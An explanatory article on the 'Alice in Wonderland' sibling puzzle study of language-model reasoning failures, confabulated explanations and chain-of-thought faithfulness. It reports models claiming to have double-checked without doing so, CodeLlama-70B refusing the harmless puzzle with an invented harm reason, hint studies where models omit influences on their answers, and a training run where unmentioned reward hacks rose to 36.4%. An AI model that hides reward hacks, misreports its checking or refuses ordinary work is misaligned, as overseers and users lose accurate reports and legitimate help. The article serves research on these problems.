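# Marianna Nezhurina's findings on overconfident wrong answers and confabulated explanations in language models

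## What is the Alice problem, and how often did language models fail it?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and then generate text of their own, including answers to questions and explanations of those answers. Wrong answers are harder for a reader to allow for when they come with a declaration of certainty and an argument that looks sound than when they come with a sign of doubt. Overconfidence means stating more certainty in an answer than the model's accuracy on such questions warrants. The machine-learning researcher Marianna Nezhurina and three co-authors use the word "confabulation" for a persuasive pseudo-explanation that supports a wrong answer. In June 2024 they reported overconfidence and confabulation in leading language models, which had failed a one-line puzzle about a girl named Alice and her siblings.

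Nezhurina found the original puzzle and ran the first experiments, in which one model after another failed it. Jenia Jitsev led the project, Mehdi Cherti arranged access to many of the models and wrote part of the code, and Lucia Cipolina-Kun ran further experiments. All four work at LAION, an open-source AI lab, and at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Cipolina-Kun is also at the University of Bristol.

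Their paper has had three titles. The title of the June 2024 preprint included the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown". Helmholtz, the German research association to which Jülich belongs, soon publicised it in *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown*, which included Jitsev's remark that discussions and inquiries were overwhelming the team. *Alice in Wonderland*, the version for a NeurIPS conference workshop later that year, had "severe generalization and basic reasoning deficits" in its title instead. The authors kept revising the preprint until March 2025. The journal version, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues' *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in January 2026. The claim in the title has therefore narrowed from reasoning in general to generalization, which here means solving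 a fresh instance of a problem as reliably as the last one.

### The puzzle and the test

In the "Alice in Wonderland" (AIW) problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has four sisters and one brother, her brother has five sisters, because Alice is also his sister. The answer is always M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. Models that failed usually answered M, here four, which leaves Alice out. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still gives a reply ending in "4 sisters" as an example of a failed word problem.

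The main experiments used four variations of the puzzle:

| Variation | Alice has | Right answer | Answer that leaves Alice out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 | 1 |

The team describes these variations as the same problem with different numbers. The order also changes, with sisters mentioned first in variations 2 and 3, but neither change should matter to anyone who understands the question.

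The team followed the puzzle with one of three main kinds of instruction. The standard prompt was to solve the problem and give the answer in a fixed format. The second was to think carefully and double-check the path to the solution. The third was to give only the answer, as a baseline for what a model could do without writing out any steps. The team collected at least 30 replies for each combination of model, variation and prompt, and the correct response rate is the share that were right. They also read replies from the weaker models and corrected the score where several mistakes had happened to cancel out and produce the right number.

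Thirty replies are enough to show the differences that matter here. If a model is right with probability *p*, the standard error of its measured rate over *n* replies is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At *p* = 0.5 that is about 0.09 for 30 replies and 0.065 for 60, so chance cannot turn a rate near 0 into one near 1. Repeating the puzzles does not add variety, however. The team ran the models at a low "temperature", a setting that makes repeated replies resemble one another, and the hundreds of replies concern only four puzzles. An average over those four is therefore a rough guide to how a model would do on family puzzles in general. Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of diversity in the variations as a key limitation.

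### How often the models were right

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did clearly better than the other models, but even they were right only about half the time. Command R+, which Cohere advertised for business use, never solved the puzzle. The last column of the table below gives each model's score on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average rate, without the answer-only prompt | Average rate, with it | GSM8K |
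|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.589 | 0.65 | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.507 | 0.43 | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 0.480 | 0.37 | 92% |
| Command R+ | 0 | 0 | 71% |

The preprint and journal versions report different averages, shown in the two columns, because the preprint includes the answer-only prompt and the journal's main figures leave it out. The preprint's averages are 0.649 for GPT-4o and 0.431 for Claude 3 Opus. Most other models stayed well below 0.4 either way. In the team's widest comparison, only five of the 58 models exceeded 0.2, though some of the 58 had only a handful of replies.

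GPT-4's average of 0.48 came from solving some versions of the puzzle reliably and failing others just as reliably. It was right almost every time on variation 4 and almost never on variation 3, over 60 replies each, and the pattern was much the same under all three prompts. A user who asked about four sisters and one brother, doubted the answer and tried again would most likely have got the same wrong answer, "four".

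Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, averaged about 0.3, ahead of many newer models. The team traced nearly all of that average to variation 3, the one GPT-4 failed, so variation 3 is not simply harder than the others. It is difficult to see what property of the puzzle could produce both results.

### What the control questions rule out

A model might fail the AIW problem for a simple reason, such as misreading the numbers or not working out that "she" makes Alice a girl. To check for this, the team kept the opening sentence and changed the question. One control asked how many siblings Alice has (N + M), another how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), and a third how many girls there are in total (M + 1). The team chose the numbers so that the right answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2.

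Most models answered these control questions well, including models that were almost never right on the original problem, and the large differences in accuracy between variations mostly disappeared. NuminaMath-7B, a small model that had won a competition for AI systems on olympiad-style mathematics, was among the exceptions, and its accuracy still varied widely on the question about girls. For most models, though, the controls rule out trouble with parsing the sentence, basic family relations and addition.

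The question about girls is the most informative of the three. In variation 3 it has the same opening sentence, numbers and answer (five) as the AIW problem. The AIW problem differs only in requiring the model to see that the girls in the family are the brother's sisters. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the difficulty to this shift from Alice's point of view to her brother's, and the control results fit that reading well. Nezhurina and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that the models fail to recognise one problem structure across its instances. The swings in accuracy between variations are better evidence for this conclusion, because GPT-4 did not fail all four variations, as it should have if it simply could not take the brother's point of view.

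Some replies also contain sound reasoning from start to finish. In one case where Alice had three brothers and three sisters, Claude 3 Opus picked one brother, counted Alice's three sisters as his, and then added Alice herself to reach four. The authors therefore call the models' reasoning "fragile" rather than absent.

### Is the puzzle a trick, or ambiguous?

One objection is that the puzzle has no definite answer, because families can include half-siblings and step-siblings. If Alice shares only her mother with a sister and only her father with a brother, that sister may not be the brother's sister. The authors acknowledge that the answer M + 1 assumes the siblings all have the same parents, and they call this assumption common sense.

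Their better reply to the half-sibling objection is a version of the problem about friends instead of family. Alice has, for example, four female friends and one male friend, and the question is how many female friends the male friend has. The text adds that all the people mentioned are friends with each other and have no other friends, so the answer is five, counting Alice. The success rates of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still differed widely between variations. The original results also count against the objection, because doubts about half-siblings apply equally to variations 3 and 4, yet GPT-4's rates on those two were at opposite ends of the scale.

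The objection that the puzzle is a trick is slightly stronger, because the tempting answer is wrong and a hurried person might well give it. The authors write that adults, and arguably children, can solve the puzzle easily, but they did not test any people, so their comparison with humans rests on judgement. The comparison between variations of the puzzle does not depend on that judgement. A person who falls for the trick should do so about as often with four sisters as with one.

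Models released after the puzzle became public may have seen it in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a few weeks after the puzzle first appeared, answered the original correctly almost every time. Its success rate collapsed on a new version, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven, counting Bob). The team suspects that the original puzzle had leaked into the training data. It could not inspect that data, but fine-tuning another model on the puzzle produced a similar pattern.

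### Reasoning models and later systems

All the rates so far come from conventional models. In September 2024, companies began releasing reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The team's main comparison of these models used the friends version and two harder ones, and left out the original and the Alice-and-Bob version to limit the effect of leaked puzzles.

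Reasoning models did much better, but most still had success rates that differed widely between variations of the problem. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, averaged 0.588 on the friends version, with rates ranging from nearly 1 on one variation to about 0.2 on another. It scored 0.973 on MATH-500, a set of far harder competition problems. One smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning scored 0.943 on MATH-500 but 0.003 on the friends version. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, also ran the friends version on models trained on another model's reasoning. Mid-sized ones clearly beat the largest conventional models, but their success rates still differed strongly between variations.

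The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored near 1 on most versions, including a harder one about cousins. In one instance of that puzzle, Alice has one sister and one brother. An aunt on her mother's side has no children and six nephews and nieces. An uncle on her father's side has two sons and five nephews and nieces. Alice and her two siblings are counted among the nephews and nieces on both sides, so she has 6 − 3 = 3 cousins on one side and 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 on the other, for a total of seven. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 0.2 on this version. o1-preview was less consistent on a puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues, scoring below 0.6 on one variation and above 0.8 on another. On the same puzzle, o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, went from above 0.9 to below 0.1 when a single number changed. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so leakage could also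 have helped o1-preview.

Nobody appears to have published correct response rates on the AIW problem for models released in 2026. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), which proposes that models lay out their reasoning as a graph, includes one correctly solved instance, which is not enough to establish a rate. The AIW rates from 2024 and early 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do in mathematics, because AI systems have since gone from solving competition problems to proving long-open conjectures.

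The closest test of newer models uses riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared models' accuracy on riddles that need an inventive answer and on altered versions that contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, and GPT-5.4 from 91.1% to 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell much less, from 97.8% to 91.1%. In 77.8% of trials on the altered versions, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned as if there were a trick. Llama 3 70B made a similar mistake on the Alice problem in 2024, when it called the question "a classic lateral thinking puzzle" before giving a wrong answer. Riddles are a different task, so the scores cannot be used as AIW rates, but they show that some models of early 2026 could still do very well on the harder-looking form of a question and badly on the plain one.

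## Did better prompts or requests to check the answer help?

To get more correct answers to the AIW problem, Nezhurina's team reworded the question, asked models to check their work, took the most common of several answers, and told models that their answers were wrong. They also showed models some solved examples and trained one model on the problem itself. Several of these methods raised the average correct response rate, but none made a model reliable on both the problem and close variations of it.

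Averages are a poor guide to reliability. A model that always solves two variations and never solves the other two averages 0.5, and so does a model that is right half the time on all four. To separate such cases, the team proposed a robustness score in *Alice in Wonderland*. It multiplies the average rate by a measure of how evenly the successes are spread over the K variations:

R = H × (average rate), where H = −(1/log K) Σ xᵢ log xᵢ

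Here xᵢ is variation i's share of the model's total success. The even model has H = 1 and R = 0.5, while the uneven one has H = 0.5 and R = 0.25. Llama 2 70B has a higher average rate than the newer Llama 3.1 70B but a lower R, because nearly all of Llama 2 70B's successes came from one variation. The team used R to rank models, but judged the remedies by average rates and by the rates on each variation.

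### Instructions to think, and a redundant fact

The prompt that asked for careful thought and double-checking gave better average results than the standard prompt, so the team used it for most later experiments to avoid putting the models at a disadvantage. Adding the words "step by step" made no further difference. With the careful-thought prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus still went from nearly always right on some variations to nearly always wrong on others.

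GPT-4o may not have gained from writing out its steps. Its average was higher in the preprint, which counts replies to the answer-only prompt, than in the journal version. This is only weak evidence, because the journal average also includes replies to the "step by step" wording.

Another experiment changed the opening of the puzzle to "Alice is female and has...". The pronoun "she" already gives that information, yet average accuracy rose for most models that had already got some answers right. Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B improved on every variation, while the small Llama 3 8B stayed near zero. GPT-4o was right almost every time on variations 2 and 4, but its accuracy dropped sharply on 1 and 3, so this change also failed to eliminate the large differences between variations.

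The extra words may have helped partly by reminding the models to count Alice, but irrelevant changes also affected the averages. When the team added 60 to every number, so that Alice had 63 brothers and 66 sisters, most models did worse and Llama 3 70B did better. The larger numbers contain no hint about Alice, so a higher average is weak evidence that a model has understood the problem. The reminder also has a practical drawback, because a user has to know what the model is overlooking to write it.

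### Claude 3 Opus's "double-checked" reply

One reply from Claude 3 Opus shows how little a request to double-check can achieve. The puzzle was variation 3, with four sisters and one brother, and the prompt asked for a check. The reply has four numbered steps:

1. Alice has four sisters and one brother. This repeats the question correctly.
2. Alice's brother belongs to the same family. This is also correct.
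3. All of Alice's sisters are her brother's sisters too. This is correct, and it means that he has at least four.
4. Her brother therefore has the same number of sisters as Alice, four. This does not follow, because Alice is his sister but not her own.

The model then wrote, "I've double-checked the reasoning and can't find any mistakes in the logic." No second calculation appears between step 4 and that sentence. Counting the girls in the family would have given the right answer, since all five are the brother's sisters. The same model did include Alice in its count in the correct reply described earlier, after writing "But wait!" The prompt printed with that reply contains no request to check anything.

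The team also tried a more elaborate form of self-verification, asking for three solutions with different results, followed by an evaluation and a final choice. This is an awkward request for a puzzle with one answer, because at least two of the solutions have to be wrong. Cohere's Command R+ was given this prompt with a version of the puzzle in which Alice has four brothers and one sister, so each brother has two sisters. Its third solution correctly found two sisters for each brother, but then multiplied by the four brothers to get eight. In its evaluation, the model rejected eight as unnatural and chose its first solution, four, which it called a commonsense reading.

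### Why majority voting fails

Majority voting means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. It helps when the right answer is also the most likely one. It did not help on variation 3, where even GPT-4o's most common answer over 60 replies to the thinking prompt was four, which is wrong.

Suppose that each reply is independent and has a 20% chance of being right, and that the wrong replies all give the same number. The chance that at least three out of five are right is

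10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. A single reply would have done better, at 20%. More votes make matters worse, and with 25 replies the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time. The assumption about wrong replies is fairly realistic for the stronger models, whose answers clustered on M and M + 1. Smaller models such as Llama 3 8B scattered their answers more widely.

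On variation 4, the most common answer from GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus was correct, so voting would have helped. Voting therefore widens the gap between variations, pushing high rates of correct answers towards 1 and low rates towards 0. It also misleads the user, because five matching replies look like confirmation on either variation.

Nezhurina and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, whereas voting usually relies on more varied replies. But they found the same main pattern at other settings, and they kept the finding about voting in the journal version.

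### Solved examples and further training

Solved examples worked well as long as the next question looked the same. The team gave base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, a few solved instances of the puzzle, and the models then solved a new one easily. The team then kept the examples but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has. The answer is N, the number of brothers Alice has, but the models still added one to the number of sisters.

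A further test replaced the numbers with letters, so that the right answer was the formula M + 1. Llama 3 70B sometimes produced it after seeing numerical examples, but the models often answered M, N + M or a plain number. Without examples, even stronger models struggled with the letters. GPT-4o scored below 0.05 and Claude 3 Opus below 0.1. The experiments with examples were few and came without success rates, so they show that the shortcut occurs but not how often.

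Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen data, had a larger effect. The team used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had scored close to 0 on the puzzle. They trained it on generated instances of the puzzle, including the four test variations, mixed with ordinary instruction data. Its rate of correct answers rose to nearly 1 on most variations and stayed high when Bob replaced Alice, but collapsed on the version with both Alice and Bob, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also done badly.

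The high scores are weak evidence of understanding, since the test variations were in the training data. The collapse is more informative. The answer in the Alice-and-Bob version is Bob's brothers plus one, so a model that had learned to add one to the sisters would be wrong on three of the four variations. That would match the behaviour of the base models, although the experiment did not test whether the fine-tuned model used the same shortcut.

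Training on reasoning in general carried over better. S1.1-32B was made by training a conventional model on about 1,000 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, none of them about Alice. It averaged 0.698 on the friends version, ahead of DeepSeek-R1. The largest conventional models stayed well below 0.2 across the friends version and two harder puzzles. Another model improved substantially after training on reasoning that nobody had checked for correctness, though less than its counterpart trained on checked reasoning. All of these models' scores still varied widely between versions of the puzzles.

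### Telling a model that it is wrong

The remedies so far gave the model no sign that its answer was wrong. An appendix to *Alice in Wonderland* describes conversations in which the user rejected a wrong answer and pressed the model to find the mistake. It names two models, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, but doesn't give the number of conversations, the typical number of exchanges or the success rate. Most attempts failed, and the authors call successful revisions "very rare". In the one printed example, Llama 3 70B gave three wrong answers, with the user objecting repeatedly, before it reached the right one.

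The authors write that the models "eagerly agree" to revise their solutions but also show "high resistance" to changing them. Both can be true, because a model could politely agree to revise its solution, go through what looked like a check and give the same number again. Command R+ sometimes insisted that its solution had been correct.

The user asked for a revision only when the answer was wrong, so there was no control to show whether the models would also change right answers. This makes the Llama 3 70B example hard to interpret. The model may have found its mistake, or it may have just tried another number because the user challenged it. When a puzzle's answers are small whole numbers, a few new guesses will often include the right one.

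A small calculation shows why the missing control matters. Let *a* be a model's accuracy, *c* the chance that it corrects a wrong answer when challenged, and *s* the chance that it abandons a right one. If the user challenges every answer, accuracy becomes

a + (1 − a)c − as

With the hypothetical values *a* = 0.8, *c* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, accuracy falls to 0.78, even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. The conversations provide evidence only about *c*, the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers, but a user who doesn't know the answer also needs to know *s*, the rate at which it abandons right ones.

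Nezhurina and colleagues claimed in the preprint's abstract that standard interventions fail, including repeated requests to reconsider. They dropped that claim from the journal abstract, and they no longer list an inability to revise wrong solutions among the observations in the main text. The narrower version is easier to defend because the finding on conversations rests on examples, while the findings on prompts and voting rest on dozens of replies per variation.

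### Later research on self-correction

Before the Alice experiments, Jie Huang and colleagues had reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried. They also pointed out that some earlier successes at self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. In the Alice conversations, models had similar help because the user objected only to wrong answers, but most revisions still failed.

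An outside tool might have helped more. The team asked models to rewrite the puzzle as a small database with a query that would compute the answer. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B wrote correct queries for variation 3 but answered four in the same reply, when the correct answer was five. It usually answered five when the team gave it back only the queries and asked what they would return, but it was often wrong again when given the whole reply, prose included. Running the queries would have shown that the answer of four was wrong. This would not have helped every model, because GPT-4o, which did much better on the puzzle itself, failed to write correct queries.

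De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, described a model that corrected itself after a one-word question. The tasks test the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Anthropic's Claude, with its thinking mode off, answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, and explained that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude replied, "You're right to question this! Let me reconsider", and concluded that Jake expects toys, because he put them there and wrote the label himself.

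This is a single example, and the first explanation had sounded reasonable too. The researchers took it as a sign that the model had the necessary ability but did not consistently find the right reasoning. Their procedure is closer to a controlled test than the Alice conversations were, because they asked conventional models the follow-up question after both right and wrong answers. However, they gave half marks for a well-explained change of answer in either direction, so the scores do not show how often the question helped and how often it hurt.

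Reconsidering led DeepSeek-R1 away from a right answer. In the version of the story it was given, a friend tells Jake that the box contains toys, and Jake believes him. R1 was asked whether it is true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, is delighted to find the box. It first reasoned that he should not be. After going back and forth, it treated the statement in the question as part of the story and answered that he is.

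De Haan and colleagues also compared Claude with thinking on and off, using 14 questions with small changes designed to mislead. With thinking off, it earned full marks on four questions, half marks on six and nothing on four. With thinking on, all six half marks became full marks, and the four zeros stayed at zero. In those four questions, a character could see where an object was because its container was transparent or because it lay on something rather than in it. No model in the study solved them fully. The researchers suspect that the questions require picturing the scene, though questions that no model fully solves may also be less clear than intended.

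More thinking can also replace one kind of error with another. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues on questions about where a story character believes an object is. The character is mistaken in the false-belief questions and right in the true-belief questions. The scores below are percentages for two OpenAI reasoning models at low and high reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
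|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

At high effort, o3-mini became almost perfect at recognising when a character was mistaken but much worse on true-belief questions, where nobody was mistaken, so its average did not change. The stronger o1 improved with extra effort, but only on the true-belief questions, and it still got about half of those wrong.

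## What did the false explanations say, and can a model's explanation be trusted?

Nezhurina and colleagues use "confabulation" for several quite different kinds of reply. They call the tendency "frequent" among models that often failed the AIW problem, but they print only selected examples and give no count for any kind. They published the raw replies, so others could count each kind.

### The kinds of false explanation

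Some replies contained algebra with no bearing on the question. OLMo-7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, received the puzzle with letters instead of numbers. Alice had X brothers and Y sisters, so the right answer was Y + 1. Under the heading "ELEMENTARY ALGEBRA", the model produced what looked like a worked solution, but its steps didn't follow from one another. It set out to find the number of brothers, which the question had already given. It announced a division by X + Y but never did it, and said it was adding 5 to both sides of an equation but added it to only one. It then listed five possible results, from x to x + 4, but gave x − 4 as its answer.

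When asked for three solutions with different results, Command R+ presented its choice among incompatible answers as a weighing of options. In that reply, described earlier, it preferred four to eight. The preferred solution gave each of the four brothers one sister, Alice, and then reported four sisters "in total", which counts Alice four times. The rejected answer of eight also came from multiplying by four, and the model's evaluation never counts the girls.

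With the same prompt and puzzle, Command R+ also brought in gender identity. It first swapped the numbers, giving Alice four sisters and one brother instead of four brothers and one sister. The right answer to the swapped puzzle is five, which one of the model's three solutions reached. The model then suggested that some of the sisters might identify as non-binary, which would give the brother anywhere from three to five sisters, and settled on four as the most inclusive answer. Four is just the number of Alice's sisters in the misread puzzle, and the remarks about identity contributed nothing to it. They do distract from the swap, which is the mistake a reader would need to find.

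CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model for programming, refused to answer. It apologised, wrote that an answer might perpetuate harm or discrimination, including towards a person with Down syndrome, and offered to help rephrase the question respectfully. The puzzle mentions no such person. The authors also count this as a confabulation, which stretches their definition because the invented reason supports a refusal rather than a wrong answer. The response is also unlikely to give anyone a false belief about Alice's family.

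### Sound and unsound steps can look alike

Explanations that resemble good ones are more troublesome. In the question, Alice had four brothers and one sister. Llama 3 70B called it a lateral thinking puzzle and broke it into short bullet points, the second of which reads "Alice also has a sister (herself)". From this false premise, the model correctly reasoned that each brother would have one sister, since Alice would be the only girl in the family.

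Claude 3 Opus used the same step-by-step style in its correct reply about three brothers and three sisters, so a reader can't tell from the format which reply to believe. Both replies even add suspense, with "drumroll" in one and "But wait!" in the other.

A bad step is especially easy to miss when the final answer is right. Nezhurina and colleagues present Claude 3 Opus's solution to a version of the cousins puzzle as an example of fully correct reasoning. In that puzzle, Alice has three sisters, and her mother's sister has seven nephews and nieces. Four of the seven are Alice and her sisters, which leaves three cousins. Claude wrote that Alice's mother has seven nephews and nieces, including Alice and her sisters, who are the mother's own daughters. Subtracting four still gives the right answer because the seven are the aunt's nephews and nieces, but this small slip makes the explanation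 invalid as written.

The team caught larger errors of this kind when it corrected the weaker models' scores by hand, but does not say how many. *Alice in Wonderland* reports that most of the larger models' right answers came from correct reasoning.

A made-up example shows how such accidents happen. Suppose a model adds up Alice's brothers and sisters and then subtracts two. If she has three brothers and six sisters, it gets seven, which is right, but if she has one brother and four sisters, it gets three instead of five. Varying the numbers therefore exposes some false reasoning that checking a single answer would miss.

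### Valid, faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is valid if its steps support its conclusion, and a reader can check this from the text alone. It is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer, but readers need evidence beyond the text to check that. Whether it is persuasive depends on its readers. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others.

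The AIW replies are good evidence that models give invalid explanations, but much weaker evidence that those explanations are unfaithful. Claude 3 Opus's "double-checked" reply includes the inference that Alice's brother has as many sisters as Alice does. The model may have reached four that way and accurately reported a faulty inference, or it may have reached four by some other route and produced steps to match.

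The word "confabulation" favours the second reading. In medicine it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented accounts, usually without meaning to deceive. Applied to a language model, it suggests that the explanation came after the answer and had little to do with it, and perhaps also that the model believes what it wrote, but Nezhurina's experiments didn't test either idea.

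Nezhurina and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved variation 4 and failed variation 3 in much the same way when the prompt allowed only an answer, so the difference between the two did not depend on written steps. The steps could merely accompany an answer the model would have given anyway, or the model could be making the same faulty inference whether or not it writes it down.

### Experiments on faithfulness

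Researchers can test faithfulness by altering a model's written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this by inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the steps, among other changes. If a model gives the same answer despite corrupted reasoning, it was probably not relying on that reasoning. The models relied heavily on their steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. These results predate reasoning models, so they don't show that the trend holds for current systems.

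Contradictory answers can also reveal unfaithful explanations. If a model argues that one river is longer than another, then argues just as fluently for the opposite when the question is reversed, something other than the stated arguments is probably determining its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used such contradictions and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than conventional ones, but not entirely faithful.

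The most extensive data come from tests with planted hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, ranging from school subjects to graduate-level science, and added six kinds of hint about the answer. Some hints played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, while others were presented as metadata or as information the model should not have had. A model's written reasoning should mention any hint that changed its answer, and Young used pattern matching and a panel of three language models to check whether it did.

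The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate of any model, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Across the models, the hints acknowledged least often were those that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to agreement with the user (53.9%). The low rate for agreement with the user matters in ordinary use because people often reveal which answer they expect.

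In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and then systematically suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

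These percentages are less exact than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more than they would by chance. The total of 41,832 runs also implies only one run per model, question and condition (six hints and no hint). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues against relying on single runs because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. Some of the changes Young attributes to hints may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

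Training can make a model less likely to disclose its reward hacks (tricks that earn credit without doing the task properly). The Gemini 4 Argon safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that in a small Google training run that put pressure on the written reasoning, the share of reward hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

All of these tests infer the model's process from its behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the process more directly by tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done this, it gave the method taught in school, which is to add the ones,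 carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is valid and gives the right answer, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that the model had used a different one.

*From Plausible to Actionable* concludes that models' explanations of themselves are "questionably faithful" and unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It also points out that this is difficult to measure because asking for an explanation can change how well a model performs, so the model may give a different answer than it would have given without explaining.

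*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable, but uses a different standard. Under this standard, an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. The test compares predictions by observers who have seen only the model's answer with predictions by observers who have also seen its explanation. The paper reports that models' explanations do help. The standard is practical because it measures what most users want from an explanation and does not require access to the model's internals.

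The AIW problem allows a rough version of this test. If Claude 3 Opus followed the rule in its "double-checked" explanation for variation 3, it would answer "one" on variation 4, where Alice has one sister. Its most common answer there was two, which is correct. Its sound explanation for the family with three brothers and three sisters is also a poor guide, because an observer relying on it would expect success on variation 3. These two replies aren't an experiment, but they illustrate how a model whose accuracy varies widely between variations can give explanations that don't help predict its answers to other questions.

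### Do explanations persuade people?

Nezhurina and colleagues describe the false explanations as persuasive and warn that they could mislead users, especially those who can't easily check an answer. They did not show the replies to any readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge a model's answers, in experiments with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

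In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models' own confidence is the probability they assigned internally to their answers. Participants could not see these probabilities.

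| Model | Type of question | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Participants did only slightly better than guessing, even though the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

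A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made participants more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 0.54 on this task with long explanations and 0.57 with replies of about nine words, which contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words.

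Steyvers and colleagues obtained each answer to the multiple-choice questions before asking the model to explain it, so the explanations could not have shaped the answers. The study is therefore a good test of how well explanations written after the fact persuade readers, but it is less direct evidence about replies that give the steps before the answer.

Expressions of doubt helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones when the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked expertise in the subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. They had agreed with the model in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the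 same questions.

The models in this study are now old, and the questions were hard for the participants. In contrast, anyone can check an answer to the AIW problem by drawing the family. False explanations probably mislead readers less there than in law or medicine, where most users lack the knowledge to check them.

### What written steps are still good for

Written steps often lead to better answers, which is the main reason models produce them. Lanham and colleagues found that the improvement did not seem to come only from the extra computation or from the particular wording, which suggests that the content of the steps contributes to it. Reasoning models' higher scores on the friends version of the puzzle also suggest this. But Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, cites work in which even invalid written reasoning improved performance on certain tasks. Similarly,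 a model in the AIW experiments improved after training on reasoning that nobody had checked.

The steps also let a reader find a mistake. If Llama 3 70B had answered only "one", a user would have had to solve the whole puzzle to check it. Because the model showed its steps, the user only needs to notice the word "herself". The faulty inference in Claude 3 Opus's "double-checked" reply is just as easy to find. Both explanations were useful, despite their confident tone, because a reader could check them.

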